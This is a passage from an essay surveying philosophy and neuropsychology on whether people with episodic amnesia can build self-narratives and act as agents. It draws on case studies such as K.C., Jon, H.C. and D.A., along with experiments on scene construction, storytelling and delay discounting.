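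Their notion of a self-narrative is quite loose, though. They reject the idea that a person must see her life as a story, and they allow her narrative to consist of overlapping and even conflicting fragments. Strawson might have little objection to that. Perhaps, too, what helped Saks was accepting a description of herself as a person with schizophrenia, which she could do without fitting it into a story.

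### Life stories and their endings

Camp, who counts labels and metaphors as frames alongside stories, argues that treating one's life as a story can make it harder to know what to do, because the end of a story determines what the earlier events meant. Missing the 7.10 was a stroke of luck if the woman meets her future husband on the next train, but a disaster if her brother dies before she arrives. If who she is depends on the story of her whole life, she can't yet know what any of it means, or what the story requires her to do next, because her life isn't over.

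She can guess at the ending. If she assumes that her life is a romantic comedy, she will talk to the man in the next seat. But the more specific her guess, the more alternatives she overlooks, and the guess may become self-fulfilling. Camp thinks this is especially dangerous after a trauma such as rape or war. The trauma disrupts the person's sense of where her life was going and can then become the centre of a new story, often one in which she blames herself.

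Frames other than stories can guide people without needing an ending, although each has drawbacks. A label such as "mother" suggests what to do, but it can oversimplify the person it describes. A metaphor is more flexible, so its guidance is less definite. A telling detail, such as rolling one's socks into neat columns, suggests a whole character but leaves open how that character would deal with a burst pipe. Games supply goals and rules, so a player takes on a role by acting it out, but they can draw her away from the messiness of ordinary life. Even a stock phrase may be enough to keep a resolution steady. Camp's example is someone trying to leave a bad relationship who reminds herself, "He's just not that into you." The phrase partly serves the purpose that Hinchman gave to a story told for a later self.

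Camp's argument counts against views like MacIntyre's, on which a life has the unity of a quest. It has much less force against Velleman's small stories, most of which end long before the person's life does. The woman's packing makes sense in light of a journey that she will finish on Thursday, however her life turns out. A label can't replace her running account either, because "good sister" fits packing a bag, ringing the ward and posting a card equally well, so she can't tell from it which of them she is in the middle of. Camp also grants that MacIntyre may be right that interpreting someone as acting at all means giving what she does some narrative structure, however minimal. In that sense even an Episodic with a charger in her hand has a narrative, though it may be no longer than "packing, for Leeds".

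## Can people without episodic memory construct stories?

Strawson's Episodic remembers his past but doesn't feel that it happened to the self he is now. People with episodic amnesia lack the memories themselves. If they also can't construct stories, they are poor test cases for theories of agency, because losing either ability might explain anything they fail to do. If they can, we can ask what that ability lets them do without episodic memory. Between 2007 and 2018, the experimental answer to whether they can construct stories changed from "mostly not" to "often, with help", largely because researchers changed how much of the story they supplied.

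### Scenes in pieces

Most of the patients in these experiments have damage to the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe, on both sides of the brain. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested five men who had suffered such damage as adults, along with ten healthy men of similar age and intelligence. An examiner asked each man to imagine ten situations and describe them in as much detail as he could. Seven were ordinary settings, such as a beach, a pub or a museum, and three were possible events in his own future, such as something he might do next Christmas. He had to invent each one rather than recount a memory.

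The researchers scored each description for richness, from 0 to 60. The score combined the number of details, the man's own ratings of how vivid the scene was and how present he felt in it, a scorer's judgement of its quality, and its *spatial coherence*. To measure spatial coherence, each man picked out statements that fitted what he had imagined, such as "It was a collection of separate images", and his choices were scored from −6 to +6. The patients averaged 27.5 for richness, against 45.1 for the healthy men, and 0.1 for spatial coherence, against 3.7. They could name things on a beach, but the things didn't form a single scene. Mullally and Maguire (2014), in *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*, quote a patient describing the experience: "There is no scene in front of me here."

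The patients might have had too few details to work with, or they might have been unable to fit the details together. To find out which, Hassabis and colleagues gave one patient pictures of relevant objects, along with sounds and smells, to use while he imagined further scenes. He did no better. They concluded that the hippocampus supplies the spatial setting for the details. One patient is weak evidence for this, but Mullally and Maguire report that seven new patients also imagined fragmented scenes. They add that patients could vividly imagine a single object, so their imaginations hadn't failed altogether.

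One of the original five, known as P01, was an exception. He had lost nearly half the volume of each hippocampus and had almost no reliable memories of his own past, but the scenes he imagined were as rich and coherent as those of the best-performing healthy men. His case shows that someone can lose episodic memory and still imagine scenes, though he may have relied on what remained of his right hippocampus, where a later scan found activity.

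However, someone can describe a scene without telling a story. They could describe a pub in perfect detail, down to the barman pouring a pint, without including any event that leads to another. These results therefore matter for story construction only to the extent that people need to picture scenes to tell stories.

### Thin stories

In 2009 the psychologist Shayna Rosenbaum and her colleagues tested storytelling more directly in K.C., a man with profound amnesia from widespread brain damage. They asked him to make up stories and to retell well-known ones. In both cases he could give the gist but few of the details. The researchers took this as evidence that he had trouble both generating details and binding them together.

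K.C.'s trouble with the well-known stories is surprising because familiar tales belong to semantic memory, much of which amnesia usually spares. Lynch, Keane and Verfaellie (2020) discuss similar findings in other patients, who know what words mean as well as healthy people do but give fewer details when they retell famous stories or describe the political issues of a past period. They suggest that such tasks draw on scene construction. Someone retelling Cinderella, for example, may picture the ballroom and describe what she sees. If so, K.C.'s sparse stories could be another effect of the problem that Hassabis and colleagues found, and he might have had no separate difficulty with plots.

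Missing scenery matters less to a theory of agency than missing motives would. Without his motives, the embezzler's story would be only that a man packed a suitcase and boarded a ferry. Hardt thinks stories help people act because they show why one action makes sense and another doesn't, and this version wouldn't show that.

### Is the trouble with the future a trouble with stories?

People with amnesia often struggle to imagine their own futures, but some can still construct detailed stories. In 2011, Race, Keane and Verfaellie tested patients with damage to the hippocampus or the tissue around it. The patients gave few details when they described events from their pasts or events that might happen to them. But when they told stories about drawings of fictional characters in various situations, they included as much detail as healthy people did. A general inability to narrate therefore couldn't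 explain their trouble imagining the future.

But a person can fill several minutes with detail just by describing what is in front of her. Race and her colleagues told their patients to tell a story rather than describe the drawing, but *Imagining Other People's Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory* notes that they don't seem to have checked whether the patients did so. In the same paper, H.C., a woman amnesic since early childhood, looked at photographs and imagined what the people in them were experiencing. She had no difficulty when the people were strangers. When she knew them, she did worse than healthy participants, and about half of her details merely described the photograph, compared with an eighth of theirs.

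Race and her colleagues returned to picture description in 2015 and found that patients could give plenty of details about a single picture but still fail to connect them into a coherent narrative.

Studies of other brain injuries support the idea that imagining one's future takes more than skill with stories. *Compromised future thinking* found that people with right temporal lobe epilepsy imagined their futures poorly but constructed scenes normally. In a doctoral thesis, De Luca studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area injured in Gerrans and Kennett's patients M.L. and EVR. They also had trouble imagining future events, and De Luca ruled out poor narrative ability as the cause. Hardt had suspected that M.L. and EVR couldn't put their situation into any narrative context. De Luca didn't test those two men, but the finding makes Hardt's suspicion a less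 likely explanation of what this kind of damage does. The damage also seems to differ in kind from hippocampal amnesia. *The Temporal Unfolding of Event Construction while Thinking Aloud* contrasts such patients with people who have hippocampal damage, who mainly have trouble supplying spatial details.

### Jon and H.C.

Some people have never had working episodic memory. Jon was born at 26 weeks, which left him with severe breathing problems, and his hippocampus is about half the normal volume on each side. His intelligence is above average and he did well enough at an ordinary school. But he forgets where his belongings are kept and what he has just watched on television, and he usually can't give a detailed account of what he did earlier in the day.

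Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010), in *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, asked Jon, then 28, to imagine the same ten situations as the five men. His scenes were spatially coherent and scored 42.8 for richness, well within the healthy range. A patient of similar age and intelligence whose damage occurred in adulthood scored 20.3 for richness.

H.C. produced opposite results in two laboratories. In 2010 Kwan and colleagues gave her single words, such as "coffee", and asked her to use each to imagine an event in her own future, in the next few weeks or the next few years. She did poorly. Hurley, Maguire and Vargha-Khadem then tested her in London against fourteen healthy women, using whole sentences as cues (*Patient HC with developmental amnesia can construct future scenarios*, 2011). Her average for richness was 47.5 and theirs was 48.1. She described standing in front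 of a circus tent, although she had no memory of ever going to a circus.

Hurley and colleagues checked whether scoring explained the difference by rescoring H.C.'s three future events with Kwan and colleagues' method. She still didn't differ significantly from the healthy women. The researchers concluded that single-word cues had made the first test too hard, since H.C. had to search for an idea, fit it to a particular period and keep track of both in the middle of a longer test about her past.

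The evidence that H.C. can construct scenes is stronger for fiction than for her own future. She scored slightly above the healthy average on the invented scenes, but about one and a half standard deviations below it on her own future. Under the other scoring method, she gave 28 relevant details about her future, compared with 37 for the healthy participants. Neither gap was statistically significant, but a test of three events from one person could detect only a very large gap. H.C. may be a little worse at imagining her own future than at imagining fictional scenes, and Kwan's harder test may have exposed this difference.

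Researchers have also asked whether Jon and H.C. construct scenes as other people do. P01 said a scene came to him "in one shot, in an instant". Jon said he had worked on the skill for years: "I have a starting point and then fill in the details." Jon might be relying on semantic memory, using what he knows about harbours to work out what one would contain.

In *Scene construction in developmental amnesia*, Mullally, Vargha-Khadem and Maguire (2014) scanned Jon's brain while he imagined twenty scenes and twenty single objects. Many of the brain regions that healthy people use to imagine scenes were more active when he imagined scenes than when he imagined objects, but what was left of his hippocampus was not. Both P01 and a group of 21 healthy people activated the right hippocampus more than Jon did. This supports the idea that Jon imagines scenes without relying on his hippocampus, though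 a scanner can miss weak activity and the finding comes from one person.

A story worked out from facts about harbours is still a story, so how someone constructs it makes no difference to whether they can. But it might matter to Hardt, who thinks that understanding a story involves feeling one's way through it. Jon could perhaps assemble the right events without the feelings that make one action seem like the thing to do. He rated his sense of being present in his scenes as highly as healthy men did, but Hurley and colleagues point out that such patients have never known ordinary visualising and so have nothing to compare their own with.

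### Keeping one's place

A person who forgets the beginning of a story may tell the rest badly even if they are still able to construct stories. In 2016, Dede and colleagues explored this possibility with six patients who described past and future events. The patients tended to go off on tangents and then had trouble returning to the topic. Their performance mostly recovered when the experimenter asked supportive questions to keep them on topic. Kwan and colleagues reported in the same year that extensive prompting improved the narratives of people with amnesia.

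This suggests that the earlier experiments may have underestimated the patients. But the questions may also have helped the patients construct the stories, not just keep their place in them. Asking a storyteller "And what happened then?" lets her know that something should have happened, which she would otherwise have to work out herself.

Miller, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Human hippocampal CA3 damage disrupts both recent and remote episodic memories*, also cast doubt on whether patients go off on tangents more often. They interviewed sixteen people with damage to one small part of the hippocampus, and sixteen healthy people, about events from five periods of their lives. The patients gave fewer details of the event itself for every period after the age of eleven. If they had kept wandering off the subject, one would expect them to give more details of other kinds, but they didn't.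 Dede and colleagues could answer that counting tangents doesn't measure whether someone gets back from them, which is what matters. Miller and colleagues also asked only about the past, so their patients may have been short of memories rather than unable to organise a narrative.

### The lost frog

In *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia*, the philosophers Nazim Keven and Carl Craver and the psychologists Jake Kurczek and Shayna Rosenbaum gave participants much more help, using a 24-page children's picture book with the words covered up. In the book, a boy and his dog wake to find that their pet frog has escaped from its jar. They search the bedroom and then the woods, where they meet bees, an owl and a deer that tips them into a pond. They find the frog behind a log with a mate and a brood of young, and go home with one of the baby frogs.

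Four men with episodic amnesia and eleven healthy people looked through the book and then told the story as if reading it to a child. The pictures supplied the details, so a participant who failed would be failing to connect them. A coder who didn't know which participants were patients scored each story. For content, the coder noted whether the participant had told each of thirty events fully, partly or not at all, and gave up to 102 points for 51 statements about what happens. For *local connectedness*, the coder counted how many of the thirty events the participant linked to what came before, with words like "then", with a pronoun or by giving a cause. For *global connectedness*, the participant had to say that the frog at the end was the one the boy had lost. The coder also scored, from 0 to 4, how well the participant kept up the theme of the search.

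| Measure | Healthy average | D.A. | M.H. | D.G. | S.N. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events told in full (of 30) | 19.3 | 17 | 21 | 9* | 7* |
| Events told in part (of 30) | 9.7 | 13 | 8 | 21* | 21* |
| Points for content (of 102) | 65.8 | 80 | 78 | 61 | 47 |
| Events linked to earlier ones (of 30) | 27.8 | 29 | 26 | 28 | 26 |
| Says it is the same frog (1 = yes) | 0.91 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0* |
| Keeps up the search (0–4) | 3.9 | 4 | 4 | 3* | 3* |

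*An asterisk marks a patient's score that differs significantly from those of the healthy group.*

D.A. and M.H. matched the healthy participants on every measure. D.A. named the boy Jacob, joked that he might not speak frog, and said he left his pet behind because the frog had a family now. That reason isn't in the pictures, so D.A. must have supplied it himself.

D.G. and S.N. did less well. They told far fewer events in full and mentioned the search less often, and S.N. never said that the boy had found his own frog. Keven and his colleagues suggest that D.G.'s weaker verbal fluency and S.N.'s weaker executive function, which includes planning and self-control, may explain this. They also note that both men had been injured more recently than the other two. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the results.

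Some of the asterisked results are weaker evidence of impairment than they seem. One of the eleven healthy participants also failed to say that it was the same frog, and one also scored 3 for keeping up the search. Even S.N. was close to normal at linking neighbouring events.

### What four patients can show

As a group, the four men differed significantly from the healthy participants only in keeping up the search. But a test with four patients can miss large differences, so this result doesn't show that amnesia leaves every other part of storytelling unharmed. For example, the patients told an average of 13.5 events in full and the healthy participants 19.3, a gap of about one and a half standard deviations that was not statistically significant.

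The global connectedness result has the same problem. Three of the four patients passed, but if half of all people with this kind of amnesia would fail, a random sample of four would include at least three who passed about 31 per cent of the time. So we can infer very little from this result about how common the failure is.

The individual cases are more informative than the group, because one person who clearly lacks episodic memory but can construct a story from pictures is enough to show that such memory isn't necessary. D.A. is a better example than M.H. because he got the lowest possible score on tests of recalling a word list and a drawing after a delay, whereas M.H. scored low but not at the bottom. D.A.'s story is good evidence that people can construct stories without episodic memory, although it leaves open how many people with amnesia could do as well.

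One might object that the book put the events in order, so a participant could produce a story of sorts by describing each page and saying "then" in between. Keven and his colleagues reply that people with several other conditions, including some kinds of dementia, fail to tell this story coherently from the same book, although their words and grammar are relatively intact. This shows that the task isn't trivial, but not that it requires everything a storyteller does without a book, such as deciding what should happen next.

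### Generating and binding

Keven and his colleagues conclude that the hippocampus helps to generate the details of a story but isn't needed to bind them into a coherent whole. This explains much of the difference between the patients' stories. K.C. had to make up all the material for his story, which was thin. Race's patients were given a drawing but had to invent what came before and after it, and their stories had plenty of detail but not much coherence. D.A. got everything from the book and told the story well.

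The patient couldn't imagine a coherent scene even with pictures, sounds and smells beside him. That needn't contradict this, because "binding" the details together meant something different in the two experiments. He had to fit objects into a single space, whereas the readers of the frog book had to connect one event with the next. Each page already showed the boy, the dog and the tree in their places, so the pictures supplied the spatial layout as well as the details. A person who can't arrange a beach in his mind might still understand that the boy is calling out of the window because the frog has gone.

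The evidence therefore supports separating at least three abilities: coming up with details, placing them in a scene, and linking events into a story. Hippocampal damage in adulthood often harms the first two, but at least some people with such damage can still link events into a story. With a picture book about a boy searching for a frog, their general knowledge of frogs, boys and searches may be enough for them to follow how the events connect, and they can hold one page in working memory while they turn to the next.

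### Why none of this measures a running account

None of these tasks could show whether a person knows what he is doing and why, which is why Craver had called for a different kind of test. Telling the story in the frog book involves the boy's reasons, not the teller's own. The tasks about a person's own future are more relevant, but they don't measure intention. When Hurley and colleagues asked H.C. to imagine something she would be doing at the weekend, they scored how richly she described it, not whether she meant to do it, so she could have earned the same points for a dinner she was planning to cook as for one she had just thought of.

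The experimenters also did much of the work of keeping track of the task for the patients. Hassabis and colleagues put a card in front of each patient to remind him what he was imagining, and the examiner kept checking that he hadn't forgotten the task. In the scanner, Jon's instruction stayed on the screen in case he opened his eyes and couldn't recall what he was supposed to do. Dede's supportive questions steered patients back to their subject. These precautions were sensible, since forgetfulness could have spoiled a test of imagination. But they also made each patient's own grasp of what he was doing matter as little as possible, and that grasp is exactly what a running account consists of.

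The little evidence of running accounts comes from remarks that earned no points. S.N., who told the frog story worst, complained that it was like going back to kindergarten, and apologised when he swore. He evidently knew that he was a grown man being asked to do something childish. Halfway through, he asked aloud about the boy, "What's he looking for? He's still looking for a frog." Either he had briefly forgotten the boy's goal, or he was pretending to for the child he was supposed to be reading to, and he could recover it from the book in his hands. If he had forgotten the goal of something he was doing himself, there might have been no picture to remind him.

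## Can people without episodic memory act as agents?

In 1985 the psychologist Endel Tulving published a conversation with K.C., the man with profound amnesia whose invented stories had been thin. Tulving asked him what he would be doing tomorrow. K.C. was silent for fifteen seconds, then said he didn't know. He still remembered the question when Tulving checked. K.C. explained that trying to think about tomorrow was like being in an empty room and having someone tell you to find a chair.

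For fifteen seconds in this conversation, K.C. kept the question in mind, knew that he was the one trying to answer it, and could tell that he was making no progress. He had a running account of what he was doing, though it didn't extend to the next morning. Other writers have used this conversation to argue instead that he was trapped in the present.

In 1981, when K.C. was about thirty, a motorcycle accident erased his memories of events. If he could still act for reasons, Craver was right that agents don't need episodic memory. But acting for reasons draws on several abilities, and K.C. might have kept only some of them.

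### A grasp of the past

The philosopher Christoph Hoerl argued in 1999 that nobody can have a concept of time without remembering particular events. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To have the concept of the past is to understand that particular events happened and are now over.
2. Semantic memory doesn't supply this understanding. The woman with the bag may know that her passport is in the drawer because she put it there in June. But the fact she retains is about where the passport is now, and she can use it without thinking about June.
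3. When she remembers putting the passport away, she is aware of a particular event that is no longer happening.
4. So to have the concept of the past, a person needs at least some memories of this kind.

Many people with amnesia meet Hoerl's condition. H.M. couldn't form new episodic memories after an operation for epilepsy removed much of both temporal lobes, but he still enjoyed telling stories about the guns he had as a boy (Klein and Nichols 2012, *Memory and the Sense of Personal Identity*). K.C. is a much harder case for Hoerl, because he couldn't remember any event from his life.

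*Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014) reports K.C.'s answers to a series of questions about time. He said that people can't change the past, and that a murderer can't later undo the murder. But he said people can change the future "by doing different things". He also said that a future event won't always be in the future, "because time moves on".

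K.C. could also put events from his own life in order. Given fifteen events from 1960 to 1981, he placed ten in the correct sequence on a timeline. Four of the other five were events he didn't know about, including three accidents in which he had lost consciousness. But he placed events too close to one another and to the present, perhaps because he consistently thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

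Craver and colleagues also looked at K.C.'s attitudes, because he might have only learned to talk about time, as people blind from birth learn to use visual metaphors. If only the present were real to him, one might expect him to live for pleasure or to think nothing he did mattered. On a standard questionnaire, he scored in the first percentile for living for present pleasure and only slightly higher for fatalism. His highest scores were for feeling positive about his past and for orientation towards the future.

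His answers about regret are less reassuring. He could say what regret is, and that someone might feel it after losing a large sum of money. But he couldn't think of anything he regretted, or anything his mother or Richard Nixon might regret. He may have been contented and thought well of other people, or he may have understood regret in general without being able to think of a real example.

Reports about D.B., who developed severe amnesia after his heart stopped during a basketball game, seem to conflict. Klein and Nichols quote an earlier description of him as "unaware that he had a past", yet Craver and colleagues report that he could answer questions about past, present and future, and talk sensibly about the future in general. He may have understood that everybody has a past while having no sense of his own. If so, his answers to general questions about time are weaker evidence than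 they seem, and K.C.'s timeline of his own life is stronger evidence.

Hoerl could still say that K.C. acquired the concept of the past during thirty years of ordinary remembering. Someone like H.C., who never developed normal episodic memory, would be a better test of that reply. She scored no higher than healthy people for hedonism and fatalism, but those scores don't directly measure what she understands about time. K.C.'s answers do count against the claim that a person must go on having episodic memories to keep the concept.

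### Waiting for a larger reward

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which is called *delay discounting*. To measure it, psychologists offer choices such as $40 today or $100 in three months. A common formula for the results is V = A / (1 + kD), where V is what the reward is worth now, A is its amount, D is the delay and k measures how steeply the person discounts.

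Suppose the woman with the bag would be equally happy with $50 now or $100 in six months. Her k is then one-sixth, with the delay measured in months. The formula predicts that $100 in a year is worth about $33 to her now, and $100 in two years is worth $20. k would be very large for someone who cared only about the present, and zero for someone who ignored delays and always chose the larger reward.

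Donna Kwan and her colleagues reported in 2012 that K.C. would wait for a larger reward, but only if it was large enough. With rewards of $100 and $2,000 and delays of up to ten years, his choices were well within the range of eighteen healthy people's. A year later they found that D.A., D.G. and H.C. also discounted future rewards normally. In a further study, *Cueing the personal future to reduce discounting in intertemporal choice*, Kwan, Craver and colleagues take these results to suggest that people can value future rewards without imagining the future in detail.

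However, the review *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that people with Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment tend to discount future rewards more steeply when their episodic memory and ability to imagine the future are worse. These diseases also damage other abilities, any of which could affect how patients choose. The review also reports that healthy young adults discount less when researchers prompt them to imagine future outcomes. So imagining the future can change how much weight people give it, even if they can weigh it without imagining anything.

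K.C. also resembled healthy people in a choice that may involve anticipating regret. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but most also prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. These preferences are inconsistent on standard decision theory, since the second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four. One explanation is that people expect to regret turning down a sure thing if they end up with nothing. Craver and colleagues found that K.C. was as prone to this pattern, the *Allais paradox*, as healthy people. This is only indirect evidence that he anticipated regret, because he might simply have liked certainty.

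These experiments are good evidence that K.C. could weigh reasons about the future when someone set them out for him, but they don't show that he could act on what he decided. A person can choose $100 in three months over $40 today and forget within minutes that he is waiting for the money.

### Knowing what one is like

On Velleman's theory, an agent who wants her next step to make sense needs some idea of what she is like. K.C. seems to have had one. Tulving twice asked him which adjectives on a list described his personality, and also asked his mother to judge him. *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides, 2002) reports that K.C.'s two sets of answers agreed on 78 per cent of the traits, and that his answers agreed with his mother's on 73 per cent. Some of this agreement would occur by chance, particularly if the list included traits that nearly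 everyone claims to have.

W.J., an eighteen-year-old student, provides a neater comparison because her amnesia was temporary. After a blow to the head, she forgot most of the previous six or seven months, including her first term at college. She still rated what she had been like that term, and her ratings hadn't changed when she repeated them after her memory returned. Klein and colleagues point out that she might have been relying on memories from school, but K.C. had no such memories.

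It is less clear that people with amnesia can keep this knowledge up to date. K.C. had been a thrill-seeking extrovert before his accident but became calm and reserved after it, and he described himself as he was now. But the seven patients in *Who Are You?* gave descriptions of themselves that were stable over a year and didn't match their caregivers' descriptions. The gap shrank when the caregivers described what the patients had been like before their injuries. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) found that S.G., a man with amnesia for his past, was also less certain about his traits than healthy people were about theirs.

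People with damage to the medial temporal lobes can also say who they are in their own words. In one experiment, they completed eight sentences beginning "I am", then explained why their four highest-ranked answers were true. Like healthy people, they relied mostly on facts about their lives, but they came up with fewer of them. They had more difficulty with traits, such as being patient, than with roles, such as being a mother. They mostly couldn't recall particular events that supported their answers. Grilli and Verfaellie conclude in *Personal semantic memory* that recalling facts about one's life depends partly on the medial temporal lobes, though less than recalling events does. So amnesia can reduce the information about who someone is in their running account without removing all of it.

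A person can also know that a memory is about himself without feeling that it is his, as a case described by Klein and Nichols shows. R.B. injured his head when a car hit his bicycle. Afterwards he could remember incidents from his life, including where and when they happened and that he was involved, but the memories didn't feel as if they belonged to him. If a running account requires only that a person know which actions and intentions are hers, losing this feeling of ownership needn't have damaged R.B.'s account.

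### Learning from rewards and penalties

An agent who couldn't learn from experience would keep making the same mistakes. The evidence on whether people with amnesia can learn this way is mixed. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players choose cards from four decks. Two decks pay large sums but lose more in the long run, and healthy players gradually learn to avoid them.

In 2006, Oliver Turnbull and Cathryn Evans reported that a man with profound amnesia learned to prefer the better decks of cards normally. In the same year, Klemens Gutbrod and colleagues found that six people with amnesia from hippocampal damage didn't. Gutbrod's procedure required a ten-second wait between cards, which might have given his patients time to forget, so in 2009 Rupa Gupta and colleagues tested five more patients, with a six-second wait and with none. These patients didn't come to prefer the better decks either way.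 The wait therefore doesn't explain the difference, and most of the patients in the three studies didn't learn.

People with amnesia can learn simpler lessons. In a 1911 demonstration, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his hand and pricked a woman with amnesia as they shook hands. She later refused to shake his hand, though she didn't remember the pinprick. When he pressed her for a reason, she suggested that people sometimes hide pins in their hands. This was a good reason, and very close to what had happened, but she couldn't have said how she knew it or that it had happened to her. If he had promised never to do it again, she wouldn't have known what he meant.

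### Keeping track of the task in hand

K.C. could play cards. Besides knowing the rules, a player has to know that it is his turn, which suit the others are playing and what he is trying to do. K.C. could manage this because his working memory was intact, as was D.A.'s, according to *Memory as Social Glue* (Davidson, Drouin and colleagues, 2012). The game also helps, because the cards on the table show what has happened so far and the cards in his hand show what he can do next.

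Working memory may be too brief to sustain a whole game or conversation on its own, but other parts of the brain may help to carry information forward. In 2020, Janice Chen and her colleagues scanned D.A.'s brain as he listened to a seven-minute story. Activity in some areas towards the back of his brain resembled that of healthy listeners, and it changed, as theirs did, when the researchers shuffled the story's paragraphs. This suggests that the activity depended on what D.A. had heard at least thirty seconds earlier, even though his hippocampus was severely damaged. The study tested one man following a story about somebody else, so it doesn't show that the same areas keep track of his own reasons. But it makes it plausible that a person with amnesia can keep track of what is going on for longer than working memory alone would allow.

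Distraction can easily make people with amnesia lose track of what they are doing. Davidson and colleagues note that they can usually hold a simple conversation as long as nobody distracts them. Healthy people who lose their place can often recover it by remembering what they were doing, but someone with amnesia may have to rely on cues such as the cards on the table in a game or the person sitting opposite.

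### The man with a two-second memory

If K.C. kept a running account for minutes at a time, someone whose memory lasted only seconds would be a harder test. The only candidate in the literature is Franz Breundl, whom doctors called patient B. In May 1926, when he was twenty-four, carbon monoxide apparently overcame him at the iron foundry where he worked. The psychiatrists Ernst Grünthal and Gustav Störring studied him for several years and filmed him twice. Störring concluded that he couldn't retain anything for more than two seconds.

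Klein and Nichols say that B nevertheless had a sense of himself as an existing, continuous being. But a feeling of continuity can occur within a single moment, so this doesn't show that a person can have the "who" without retaining anything. Burge's argument requires that an intention formed at one moment still be marked as one's own when one later carries it out. A man who really retained nothing beyond two seconds could reach for a cup, but he could hardly decide to make tea and then make it, unless the sight of each thing prompted the next step.

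Störring's description of B's memory is doubtful. Some German psychologists suspected B of faking, others thought he had developed a psychiatric reaction to the original poisoning, and others pointed out that his brain showed no visible damage (Washington University in St. Louis, *Man with two-second memory subject of scholarly debate*, 2010). The dispute lasted for nearly three decades. Zangwill's *The Grünthal-Störring Case of Amnesic Syndrome* (1967) cites a 1950 re-examination, whose title presents carbon monoxide and "hysterical repression" as alternative causes, and several replies by Grünthal and Störring. Zangwill combined the two explanations, suggesting that the poisoning might first have left B confused and that a "hysterical elaboration" of his memory problem might have begun in that state.

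More recent writers have been more willing to look for a neurological explanation. Graham (2011), in *Remembering Mr. B*, tentatively proposed that B had lost control over his working memory, which directs attention and selects what to retain. Craver, Graham and Rosenbaum (2014), in *Remembering Mr B*, published alongside a translation of Störring's report, describe a nearly complete loss of short-term memory. But nobody can now examine B's brain or retest him. Even if his symptoms were genuine, his case is a poor basis for any conclusion about agency, because the central claim about him, that his memory lasted only two seconds, is disputed.

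### Episodic memory and the running account

K.C.'s case is much stronger evidence against the hypothesis Craver attacked. K.C. could answer a question because someone had asked it, choose a later reward because it was larger, and play a card in order to win. If these are actions for reasons, a person can act for reasons without being able to remember any event in his life.

K.C.'s ability to act without episodic memory doesn't show that he could act without a running account of himself. He still knew his name and much of his history from semantic memory, which could supply the "who" of such an account. Working memory could supply the "what" and the "why" while he was playing. A defender of the running account could even cite K.C. as support, since he acted competently for about as long as he could keep track of what he was doing.

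Forgetting in amnesia is weak evidence that an agent needs a running account of itself. When a distraction makes someone with amnesia forget why he got up from the table, he usually loses both his account of the action and the intention behind it, and losing the intention would be enough to stop him. To show that the account matters on its own, researchers would need to find someone who kept the intention but lost the account, and see what he then failed to do. He might, for example, keep walking towards the kitchen even after someone brought him the glass he had gone to fetch.

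### Over hours and days

The losses are much greater for plans that last longer than a conversation. After his operation, H.M. couldn't look after himself and didn't know where he was living or whether his parents were alive. D.A. had to give up his profession. Davidson and colleagues describe how a person with amnesia may ask after a friend's father, and the friend has to remind them that his father died last year. The patient has a reason to ask, since he cares about his friend, but that reason depends on the father being alive, and the patient hasn't kept track of his death.

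Davidson and colleagues also asked about the social lives of K.C., D.A. and H.C. K.C. had made no close new friends in the three decades since his accident, and D.A. had made one in two decades. With so few patients, neither number differed significantly from those of healthy men. K.C.'s and D.A.'s close relationships were mostly with family. Their weekly activities, such as swimming and pool for K.C. and poker for D.A., took place through local programmes for people with brain injuries. One question was who each man had confided in over the past year. K.C.'s mother and D.A.'s wife answered for them, since the men's memory problems might have distorted their answers.

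Suppose a volunteer drives K.C. to the pool every Tuesday. In the water, he knows that he is swimming, and he may well enjoy it and have his own reasons for swimming another length. But on Monday evening he may not know that he is going. The volunteer keeps the plan, remembers why it is a good one and would cancel it if the pool closed. So K.C. acts for reasons at the pool, but he gets there largely through other people's agency.

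H.C. manages more for herself than K.C. She finished an ordinary high school and a year of community college, uses her phone to organise her social life, and was engaged to be married when Davidson and colleagues studied her. She answered the questions about her friends herself, and her mother and fiancé gave similar answers. She has had all her life to learn ways around her poor memory, and K.C.'s brain damage was much more widespread, so the comparison doesn't show how much her phone helps her. But her case suggests that someone without normal episodic memory can carry out long plans if she has other ways to keep track of them.

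### A lifetime without reliving the past

Brain injuries rarely damage only one ability, and people with severe amnesia rarely live without help. In 2015, Daniela Palombo, Brian Levine and their colleagues described three healthy adults who said they had never been able to relive events from their own lives. The researchers called this *severely deficient autobiographical memory*. Tests supported the three adults' reports. They did badly when they had to recollect an experience, particularly something they had seen, and their brains didn't show the usual signs of recollection. But they learned and remembered normally when they could do so without recollecting an experience, and they coped well with everyday life.

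These adults are better evidence than K.C. about plans, because they can carry one through without a volunteer at the door. They have apparently been like this all their lives, so they also count against the idea that people need to relive their past to become agents. The evidence is limited, because there are only three of them and their deficiency is severe but not complete. But they can still keep the facts that a running account needs, even if they lack the experience of remembering. For example, someone like them couldn't relive Tuesday's phone call with her brother, but on Thursday she could still know that she was packing because of his operation, and unpack if he called to say it was off.

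## Do people's accounts of their own reasons match what moved them?

K.C. couldn't say what he would be doing the next day, and he knew that he couldn't. Some other people with brain damage answer such questions at once and get them wrong. A patient, M.B., told his examiner that he was looking forward to the end of their session because he had to buy new clothes at the general store, which he hadn't managed to do the day before. He then tried to leave his hospital room, saying that a taxi was waiting downstairs. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) presents him as a case of clinical confabulation, in which patients unintentionally say or do things that don't fit their past, present or future.

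M.B.'s story was false, but he seems to have been right about his own reason. He headed for the door because he believed a taxi was waiting, and that is the reason he gave. "The reason" for an action can mean the reason that moved the agent, the reason she took herself to have, or the justification she offers afterwards, and for M.B. all three were the same.

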